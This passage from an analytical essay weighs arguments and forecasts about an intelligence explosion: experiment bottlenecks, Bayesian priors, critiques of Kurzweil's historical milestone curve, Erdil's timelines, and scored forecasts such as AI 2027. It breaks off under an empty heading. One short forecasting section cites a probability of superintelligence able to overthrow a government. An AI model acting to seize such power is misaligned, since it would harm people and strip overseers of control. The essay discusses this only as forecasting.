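Experiments also take time. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect agent needed about 95 times as long to finish when each test took 100 times as long. Requiring permission for certain steps cut the better agent's advantage on digital tasks from 8.6 to 2.8, because both agents waited equally long for approval.

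The upper limit on the advantage comes largely from the way Luuk measures intelligence. Skill is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and no agent can be more than ten times as good as one with a skill of 0.1. In this model, a more intelligent agent also can't invent a quicker test or learn more from the same result. But the point about waiting is sound for work such as testing drugs or building machines. Luuk accepts that trial and error can be much faster in purely digital work, which includes most AI research. The model therefore supports the claim that superintelligence would take time to change the physical world better than it supports the claim that software couldn't improve quickly.

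### When a limited explosion is enough

The AI researcher Drew McDermott accepted that AI+ was possible but doubted that AI++ was. Chalmers replied that even if AI is never much more intelligent than people, it could still be much faster and more numerous. He imagines a system that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, which would be close enough to a singularity for most purposes.

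A more recent paper, *Rebooting the singularity*, uses a similar defence against critics such as Thorstad. It distinguishes a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives one reason to worry about speed alone: governments and other institutions would have too little time to deliberate at length or learn from their mistakes.

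Thorstad thinks people who predict catastrophe would have more to explain if they gave up the strong version. If AI improves more slowly, people and rival AIs have time to respond before any one system dominates. If it is less powerful, it may cause disasters without being able to destroy humanity. And if the danger is further away, today's safety research may be useless by the time it arrives. These are reasonable challenges to predictions of extinction. But a few years of unusually fast progress could do serious harm without causing extinction, and the third point is much less persuasive if AI is already speeding up its own development.

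### How much a low prior can do

Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence is an appeal to prior probability, the probability we should give a claim before looking at the specific evidence. Williams (2026) makes a similar appeal in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, on the grounds that "crazy things rarely happen."

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much evidence should change a probability. We turn the probability into odds and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose we give an intelligence explosion a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99. METR then estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. If we would have given that finding a 60% chance if an explosion were coming and a 30% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds become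 2 to 99, or a probability of about 2%.

The ratio is modest because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could also double the pace of progress. Thorstad's criticism of the Turing example also applies here, because METR measured only one short stretch of a long curve. The table shows the result for this ratio and for much stronger evidence.

| Prior probability | After evidence with a ratio of 2 | After evidence with a ratio of 20 |
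|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2% | 17% |
| 10% | 18% | 69% |

Even with the same strong evidence, one person can be nearly certain that there will be no explosion while another thinks it more likely than not, just because they started from different priors. "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is therefore true but not very helpful until someone says how extraordinary the claim is. If we compare AI with other technologies, most of which never accelerated for long, the prior should be low, but very few of those technologies could do the research needed to improve themselves.

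The prior also depends on the exact claim. It should be very low for a leap from human-level AI to AI++ within days, but higher for several years of much faster AI research, especially if we grant, as Thorstad does for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence.

Chalmers argues that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. McDermott had said environmental catastrophe was a more important topic, and Dennett had said the same about our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that having a hundred people think about the singularity would still leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

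### Speed, scale and direction

Williams, a philosopher who considers himself a sceptic, divides the view he doubts into three claims: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after. Each claim is partly about AI's direction and partly about speed and scale. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments challenge only the speed and scale. They are reasons to expect slower self-improvement, weaker and more uneven superintelligence, and more gradual effects.

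This description fits Thorstad's paper, which is almost entirely about growth rates, and Chollet, who accepts that AI will help to improve AI but expects the process to be slow. It fits less well with the dispute over whether intelligence is one quantity, because someone who thinks AI will always be much worse than people at some things also rejects part of the direction.

Williams also says that none of the sceptical arguments he knows of is decisive, so responsible sceptics have to allow that the other side might be right. He rejects scepticism that dismisses today's models as fancy autocomplete or predicts that progress is about to stop. His evidence includes METR's study and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at Anthropic found in November 2026 while working with Claude. The proof is relevant to Chalmers's fourth obstacle because models that are good at writing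 code have turned out to be good at advanced mathematics too. METR's study is relevant to the second because AI is already doing part of the work of building better AI.

People who agree that AI will improve AI can still disagree about how fast. AI research could double in speed and stay there, or become a hundred times faster within a year. AI is improving AI in both cases, but only the second looks like Good's explosion. Williams is right, though, that the direction matters for policy even if the sceptics are right about speed. A government still has to decide who should control AI that takes over most AI research, though it has more time to decide if it expects this to happen in 20 years instead of two.

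## The singularity as a historical curve and as a story

Futurists listed milestones for the whole of history long before anyone forecast an automated coder. The best-known list is in the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which charts major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The gaps between these events shrink so steadily that they seem to approach zero in this century.

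### How the chart works

Each point on the chart represents an event. Its horizontal position gives the number of years since the event, and its height the number of years until the next event on the list. By Kurzweil's count, two billion years separated the origin of life from the first complex cells, and 14 years separated the personal computer from the World Wide Web. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the number of years by ten. On these axes the points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

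Kurzweil gets his famous dates from trends in computing and brain research, not from this line. In 2005 he expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a judge can't tell a machine from a person, by the end of the 2020s. The science writer Adam Becker (2025) reports in *Machines of Loving Grace* that Kurzweil has repeatedly given 2029 as the date by which AI will "do everything that any human being can do". He expects the singularity in 2045, when people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

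Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is the year when growth passes a threshold he chose, a billionfold increase. It isn't a singularity in the mathematical sense, because he says growth will remain finite. He estimated that the power of information technology doubles about every year. A millionfold increase takes ten fewer doublings, so choosing that threshold would have moved the date to about 2035.

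### Why the line is so straight

Kurzweil's line stopped about 30 years before his book came out. Kevin Drum, who wrote for the *Washington Monthly*, extended it to 2005 and found that major inventions should have been arriving about once a week by then. Kevin Kelly added on his website, The Technium, that a line on such axes always seems to reach infinity around the present.

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension "utterly invalid", because a logarithmic scale of years before the present can't continue into the future. He said the charts show only that change has accelerated in the past. That is a fair answer to Drum, but it means we can't use the charts to predict when a singularity will come or whether the acceleration will continue.

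The evidence about the past is also weaker than it looks. The gap between two past events can't be longer than the time from the earlier one to the present. Suppose every gap is between a tenth and nine-tenths of that time. The points then stray from a straight line by a factor of nine at most, on a chart that covers a factor of more than 100 million, so they will look like a line. Evenly spaced events would all appear at the same height, because their gaps would be equal. The line therefore shows that the list contains many more recent events than ancient ones, but it doesn't explain why.

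One reason could be that people remember recent events in finer detail. Imagine a civilisation that has made one invention every ten years for more than 5,000 years, all equally important. A historian can't list over 500 inventions, so she picks these:

| Years ago | Years to the next invention on the list | Inventions left out in between |
|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | 2,560 | 255 |
| 2,560 | 1,280 | 127 |
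| 1,280 | 640 | 63 |
| 640 | 320 | 31 |
| 320 | 160 | 15 |
| 160 | 80 | 7 |
| 80 | 40 | 3 |
| 40 | 20 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |

This list makes a perfectly straight line on Kurzweil's axes, although the pace of invention never changed. A historian with the same habits who lived 1,000 years earlier would have found history converging on her own time.

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber noticed this problem in his own list, which converges on about 2040. His *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* asks whether the acceleration is just a by-product of how people remember the past. His later essay *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) suggests that memory may give equal space to longer and longer stretches of time, which is the rule our historian followed. Becker describes a game with the same effect, in which players name one person from each century, going backwards. Most players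 run out of names around the fifteenth or sixteenth century.

The choice of events also determines the slope. Becker points out that Kurzweil omits gunpowder, Newtonian physics, germ theory, the periodic table, the railway and the telegraph, and that his biological events are mostly steps towards humans. In the invented list, restoring three evenly spaced inventions between the first two would cut the first gap from 2,560 years to 640. The pace 5,000 years ago would then look the same as the pace 1,280 years ago.

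### Other people's lists

Kurzweil defends the line by arguing that it doesn't depend on his own selection of milestones. He charted fifteen lists, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who collected the data, thinks they are too weak for this purpose. Modis (2006) explains in *The Singularity Myth* that one list came to him without dates, so he supplied them himself, and that another consisted of his own guesses. One of Kurzweil's fifteen lists was an average of thirteen others. Only Sagan's list came with dates for the whole period.

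Modis also merged the events into 28 clusters, and *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) shows that he sorted them into time intervals that get longer further back. If we group recent events by the decade and ancient ones by millions of years, the gaps between groups will almost automatically be longer in the distant past.

Kurzweil's defence still has some force. The physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar list in Moscow without knowing about Modis's. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, finds that the two lists follow nearly the same curve, so the pattern is not one person's invention. But people who live at the same time share a view of the past, and their lists can share a bias. Old lists would be a better test. If the events in an encyclopaedia from 1900 converge on about 1900, much of the pattern probably comes from memory.

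Some of the acceleration must be real, since people invent far more in a century now than they did in the Stone Age. But even if we accept Modis's milestones, they don't tell us what happens next:

| Curve fitted to Modis's 28 milestones | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Exponential (change per milestone) | New milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and infinite change soon after 2022 |
| Hyperbola | An infinite rate of change in 2029 |
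| S-curve | New milestones in 2033, 2078 and 2146 |

Modis fitted the first and third curves and prefers the third, though he admits that it fits the past only slightly better. Korotayev fitted the hyperbola:

milestones per year = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year)

The fit is almost perfect, but so is the fit for the invented list, where the apparent rate is exactly 2 divided by the number of years before the present. Selective memory alone can therefore produce nearly the same formula. The date of 2029 also depends heavily on the last few milestones, because moving the date by 30 years barely changes the fit for events thousands of years ago.

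Korotayev expects change to begin slowing around that time, rather than the rate becoming infinite. World population is a good precedent. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster found that a similar hyperbola, with its singularity in about 2027, described population growth almost perfectly. But growth peaked in 1997, according to Modis (2025) in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*.

Modis argues that all natural growth eventually follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Using data on oil production, computer chips and population, he estimated in 2012 that by the time a trend seems to take off, it has at most 14-fold growth left. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off, but expects new ones to replace them.

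But ceilings are hard to identify in advance. Modis expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to stop at 33% for a time before a new wave of growth. Well over half of the people there are online today.

Modis now counts the arrival of AI in 2023 as the milestone he had forecast for 2033, and expects the next one in about 2050. He answers the objection about memory by saying that his forecast depends mainly on the six latest milestones, all since the Renaissance, and that people are unlikely to have forgotten anything equally important from that period. But several of the events Becker says Kurzweil left out are from that period. It's also unclear what would refute Modis's forecast. If AI could replace the best human researchers in 2027, he could treat that as part of the 2023 milestone.

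Today's forecasts of automated research don't use any of these charts. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 looks much less eccentric than it did in 2005 because the AI Futures Project's dates for similar abilities are close to it, but that agreement isn't evidence for the historical curve.

### Prophecy and profit

Some critics compare the singularity to religious prophecy. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* calls believers in the singularity a "cult" and repeats the joke that it is the "rapture of the geeks". In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compares such forecasts with Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world.

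Kurzweil makes the comparison easy. He promises an end to death and titles a section "The Singularity as Transcendence". According to Becker, he also hopes to re-create his father, who died in 1970, from documents, DNA and other people's memories. His predicted dates are also early enough that he could benefit himself. He expects that by 2029, when he will be 81, medicine will have started adding at least a year of life for every year that passes.

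None of this, including Kurzweil's wish to have his father back, shows that he is wrong about computers. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 2000, and one did in 1997. But the likeness is a reason to ask how a forecaster treats a missed date. For example, I. J. Good thought in 1962 that a machine able to design a better one was likely by 1978. If a forecaster says in advance what would count against a prediction, readers can distinguish it from a belief held regardless of the evidence.

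Other critics ask who benefits from the story. Becker notes that Google helped fund Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, and that Larry Page invited Kurzweil to work at Google. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna attack the wider hype around AI in *The AI Con* (2025). In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), El Louadi argues that talk of superintelligence distracts the public from job losses, surveillance and the concentration of computing power. He adds that such talk lets the largest companies present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety, which helps them avoid antitrust and privacy rules.

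Companies do have such interests, since investors will pay more for a company that might soon own superintelligence. But a company could also profit from persuading governments that AI is an ordinary product and needs no special rules. The AI Futures Project, whose forecast dates are among the earliest, wants companies to pause, which is unlikely to help their sales.

A claim isn't false just because someone has a motive to make it, but the motive matters more when outsiders can't check the evidence. For this reason, Anthropic's staff polls and the redacted parts of METR's report deserve some skepticism, while a public benchmark that anyone can rerun deserves much less.

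### Why detailed scenarios feel likely

Detail can also make a story more persuasive. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

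Here is an invented AI scenario, with made-up probabilities:

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A company automates its coding by the end of 2027 | 60% | 60% |
| Its research then becomes ten times faster | 50% | 30% |
| A foreign government steals the model | 40% | 12% |
| The company's own government takes control of it | 30% | 3.6% |

The full story is about 17 times less likely than its first line, but it may be more convincing because each event seems to explain the next.

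That doesn't make a fast takeoff unlikely. The chance of the first two steps is 30% whether or not anyone steals the model, and research could speed up in ways the story leaves out. A critic who rejects *AI 2027* because its exact sequence of events is improbable has said little about whether superintelligence will come soon.

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by splitting a forecast into many steps. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have a combined chance of only 11% if the steps are independent. But success at one step often makes the next much more likely. If the first step has an 80% chance and each later step has a 98% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the combined chance is 67%.

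Detailed scenarios have the advantage that people can grade them afterwards, as the AI Futures Project has done with *AI 2027*. However, IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 are difficult and contentious to score, and that he marked 102 of the 108 as entirely or essentially correct. According to Becker, some independent estimates of his accuracy are much lower. Forecasters should therefore write the marking rules in advance and let someone else apply them.

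### A sceptical paper after one year

El Louadi's paper, dated 30 November 2025, argues that sixty years after Good, nobody has observed any of the things an intelligence explosion requires. A year later, its claims about self-improvement have fared differently:

| Claim in November 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No AI has kept improving itself without people | Still holds, on the public evidence |
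| Progress shows no sign of acceleration | Out of date |
| People design all the research | Out of date for some experiments, though people still choose most of the goals |
| No leading model has come up with a new kind of architecture | Hard to check, because companies publish little about their best models |
| Each improvement costs more than the last | Still broadly holds |

The first claim is the strongest, because AI was still mainly helping people when METR studied Anthropic this autumn. The same study contradicts the claim about acceleration, which was already doubtful in 2025 because progress had sped up when reasoning models arrived.

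El Louadi's main graph could not have shown an acceleration caused by better algorithms, including any found by AI, because he calculated its line of "observed" progress from the growth of training compute and a fixed formula for how much compute helps.

A second graph shows yearly gains on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, falling from 16.1 points to 3.6 while research spending rose. But the gains had to shrink as models approached the maximum score, and rising costs don't rule out an intelligence explosion if the supply of AI labour grows fast enough to offset them.

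The sixty years without an intelligence explosion are also weak evidence against Good's idea. For nearly all of that time, AI couldn't do useful AI research, so the idea had hardly been tested.

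## How forecasters disagree and how their forecasts have scored

Forecasters who study the same evidence disagree by more than a decade about when AI will be able to do all human work. They disagree mainly about whether AI can speed up its own development through software alone, and no forecast of that has reached its target date yet. Many forecasts of benchmark scores, revenue and adoption have, and most of them were too low.

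### Erdil's case for a longer wait

Ege Erdil thinks AI could eventually cause explosive growth, but he is one of the best-known proponents of long AI timelines. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he estimated that AI would take about 20 years to automate all remote work, meaning every job people can do from home. He gave a 30% chance that this would happen within 10 years.

Many people expect a shorter wait because AI has come so far in five years and seems to have little left to learn. Erdil asks which trend they are extending. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, and workers' share of US income changes so slowly that extending that trend would imply a wait of a century or more. He prefers to extend the trend in revenue at the chipmaker Nvidia, whose customers include large technology companies as well as AI companies.

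Remote jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States, whose economy is about a quarter of the world's. Multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion worldwide, which Erdil lowers to $20 trillion because fewer jobs in other countries can be done from home. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

But Erdil expects growth to slow. Internet companies' revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since, after inflation. In his preferred forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. The table shows how much this matters if revenue has to double seven more times and the first doubling takes a year.

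| Change in the growth rate with each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| Falls by 10% | 10 years |
| Falls by 30% | 26 years |
| Halves (revenue rises by the same amount every year) | 127 years |

Erdil says his conclusion doesn't depend on the 30% figure, because any slowdown would mean a wait of decades. But a 10% fall adds only three years.

AI revenue growth hasn't slowed yet. Erdil put the whole industry's revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars a year in early 2025. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. But the internet boom lasted ten years before it slowed, so one more year of strong growth is weak evidence about the next twenty.

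Erdil also expects AI to need at least as much compute as the brains of the remote workers it replaces. He bases this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for computers. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at online research. He estimates that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips in late 2024 could do about as much calculation as four million brains. If prices keep falling and the world spends $10 trillion a year on data centres, the world could have ten times the computing power of all human brains in 20 years.

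This is a reasonable objection to expecting AI to automate the whole economy soon, but a weak one to expecting it to automate AI research. Compute equivalent to four million brains is already far more than the combined brainpower of the leading companies' researchers. If the AIs that replaced those researchers could make AI much more efficient, the rest of the calculation would change too.

The forecast depends on whether software can improve itself quickly without many more chips. In 2025 Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the supply of compute no more than doubled. He argued that a researcher's job was harder to automate than it looked, that experiments needed compute and data, and that many improvements worked only on large models. He called these arguments "not very strong" and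 put the chance at about 50% if they were all wrong. These figures imply that he was about 80% confident that at least one argument was right.

### The November debate

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, discussed the question with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in November 2026, hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel summarises Erdil as giving about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that makes AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil himself says 10–20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

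Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040. His 2025 estimate for automating remote work alone implied about 2045, so he has moved at least five years earlier, and more if full automation includes physical work. His view of the software feedback loop may have changed more, from about a 10% chance within a decade to a 10–20% chance within three years, although the two events are defined differently.

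He also expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo, by contrast, expects superintelligence by then.

Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed on a lot. Both think even a 20% chance is high enough that governments need a serious plan.

### Patel's change of mind

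Patel's own views had changed considerably that autumn. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called himself "moderately bearish in the short term". AI companies were paying other firms to build practice environments for skills such as using Excel. He argued that this made little sense if the AI companies were close to AI that could learn like a person.

Less than a year later, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. One reason was evidence from inside AI companies, such as Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February.

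The main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true while an AI company mainly wants a training method that works.

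One weakness of the comparison is that a computer can often check a proof with little computation, but the only way to check a training method may be to train a large model. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) says that most research at AI companies needs either expensive tests or a fair amount of judgment. It predicts that AI that excels only at cheap, easily checked tasks will speed up research moderately until something else becomes the bottleneck.

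In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a related complaint from a reader, Cindy Wu, that defining a good measure of progress is most of the work. Patel thinks good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods developed for one narrow test often work elsewhere. For example, the Transformer was designed for translation but is also good at generating text and images.

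Wu also doubted that AI could supply the necessary data. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, worked on the kind of experiment that Ho and Whitfill had asked for, comparing training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the main stage of training than better designs did, which supports the worry that data is a bottleneck. But most of the improvement came from better ways to filter and generate text. Machine-learning researchers do this work, so AI could plausibly learn to do it too.

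### What others expect by the end of 2028

In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a leading model will be able to train its own successor without human help. He gives only 30% for 2027. He says he relied mainly on public information.

Clark argues that AI research is mostly methodical engineering. Researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and AI is now good at many of these steps. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published papers from their code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. But on a test of improving small language models, the best agents scored 25–28%, while human researchers' versions scored 51%.

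He doesn't expect full automation in 2027 because he thinks research still needs some creativity, which AI had barely shown when he wrote. He notes that people still cited a surprising move from AlphaGo's 2016 match as the classic example of AI creativity. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, so 30% might now be too low by his own reasoning.

Redwood Research's post, from the same spring, puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. Its author says he underestimated AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks. He had expected it to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long. He also thinks the horizon on those tasks is already growing faster than exponentially, because an AI that keeps noticing and fixing its own errors can work on a project of almost any length.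 This gives some support to the curve in *AI 2027* that titotal criticised, but only for easily checked software tasks. He thinks AI's judgment on other tasks is poor and improving much more slowly.

Paul Christiano, who proposed the best-known definition of a slow takeoff and recently joined OpenAI's board, is at the far end of the range. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows AI development.

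| Forecaster | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI can train its own successor without people by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | Just under 30% |
| Kokotajlo | An explosion makes AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | An explosion makes AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government by late 2027 | 1 in 3 |

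Kokotajlo assigns a higher probability to an intelligence explosion than Redwood Research assigned to full automation, which would normally have to come first. Timing may explain some of the difference, since Kokotajlo had seen METR's study of Anthropic and Redwood's author hadn't.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Most of these forecasters write about AI for a living, so it helps to know what other researchers think. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They held the interviews in August and September 2025. They found seven of the participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

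Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. The other five worked in industry or at nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate research, what could hold it back and what to do about the risks. Field read the transcripts and identified the themes, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts.

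Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI first gets good at coding and then gradually becomes an independent researcher. Twenty called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. We can't infer from these numbers what AI researchers in general believe, because people who had thought about the subject were more likely to be invited and probably more likely to accept.

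Most participants from companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would need new ideas. Eleven participants mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI.

Each side had an explanation for the other's view. One company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched the arguments against fast progress fail year after year. An academic said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". More sceptical participants pointed out that AI companies have investors to impress. Company researchers themselves said that strong believers in fast progress often leave universities to work at the companies. These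 explanations could all be true, so affiliation alone is a poor guide to who is right.

Participants also named milestones that would change their minds or show that automation was close. Some suggested a time horizon of 40 hours, and one suggested a tenfold uplift for AI researchers. About a year later, recent models reportedly have a time horizon of a working week, and Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold uplift at Anthropic. Interviewing the same people again would show whether reaching these milestones changed anyone's mind.

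### The tournament and the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has the longest record of scored forecasts. Its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about explosive growth, also covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 169 participants on 38 questions that came due by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. AI was an exception, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored much higher than participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most.

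The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters (*A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, joined the panel in August 2025, and his comparison shows how some of the panel's forecasts have done. His own two forecasts in the table were higher than most panelists'.

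| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Median expert: 60% chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | AI solved one in September 2026 |
| Todd: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
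| Most panelists: 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The event happened before 2040, so the first forecast wasn't exactly wrong. But if its 60% was spread evenly over 15 years, it gave the event only a 4% chance in the first year. Other groups did worse on the same subject. The median AI researcher in a late-2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054, and Todd gave that a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

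Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he assumed the pace would partly return to normal. He also hadn't fully appreciated how benchmark scores rise. When scores are low, a model that has gone from 2% to 4% will next reach 8% and then 16% if it keeps improving at the same rate, so a forecaster who adds two points each time quickly falls behind.

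Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, but not always. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Respondents underestimated progress on computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and on Cybench, a test of hacking skills (62% forecast, 82% actual). They overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software (88% forecast, 81% actual).

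### How AI 2027 has scored

*AI 2027* is a good test case because it made many numerical predictions for specific dates. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 by calculating the pace of progress on each one relative to the scenario. Something that takes 12 months to reach the level the scenario expected after 6 has a pace of 50%.

Their overall figure of about 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they thought this was a worse guide. The choice of method changed the figure about as much as the next few months of evidence, which had raised their preliminary figure to 75% by July. Todd cites their August estimate of 70–90%.

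| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Uplift was also behind, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began. The time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace of a typical path from their 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph they had shared, which contained an error. The authors graded their own forecasts and published the spreadsheet so that others can check.

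A pace somewhat below 100% is roughly what the authors should have expected, because their median dates were later than the scenario's. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they tried to write down what they thought most likely on the main points, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely.

The scenario's takeoff fills 2027. If progress held steady at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 80%, it would run from about mid-2027 to autumn 2028. Both estimates assume that the second half of the scenario slips by the same proportion as the first, though the second half depends on AI speeding up research and the first mostly doesn't.

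### Too low on AI, right about the economy

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most over the 18 months to October 2026, and that experts underestimated it less. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic. Todd thinks a reader would have done well to assume that anything these leaders promised would arrive in six months would take six to 18 months.

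The company leaders look worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which records the most prominent public predictions. By September, only one of its five settled forecasts had come true. Among the misses, Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. Five forecasts is a tiny sample, and prominent predictions are likely to be extreme. Amodei's prediction also fits Todd's rule fairly well, since Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's new code by May 2026.

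Most forecasters did get the economy right. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of it would "continue pretty much as normal for a while", and AI has not changed output or employment much. But a forecaster who expected little economic change because AI would still be bad at mathematics and programming was right by luck, and deserves less trust about the next five years than one who correctly reasoned that companies are slow to adopt new tools.

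Adoption was a little faster than expected. Most panelists thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Revenue may become the exception in Todd's record, because he forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

### How much a good record is worth

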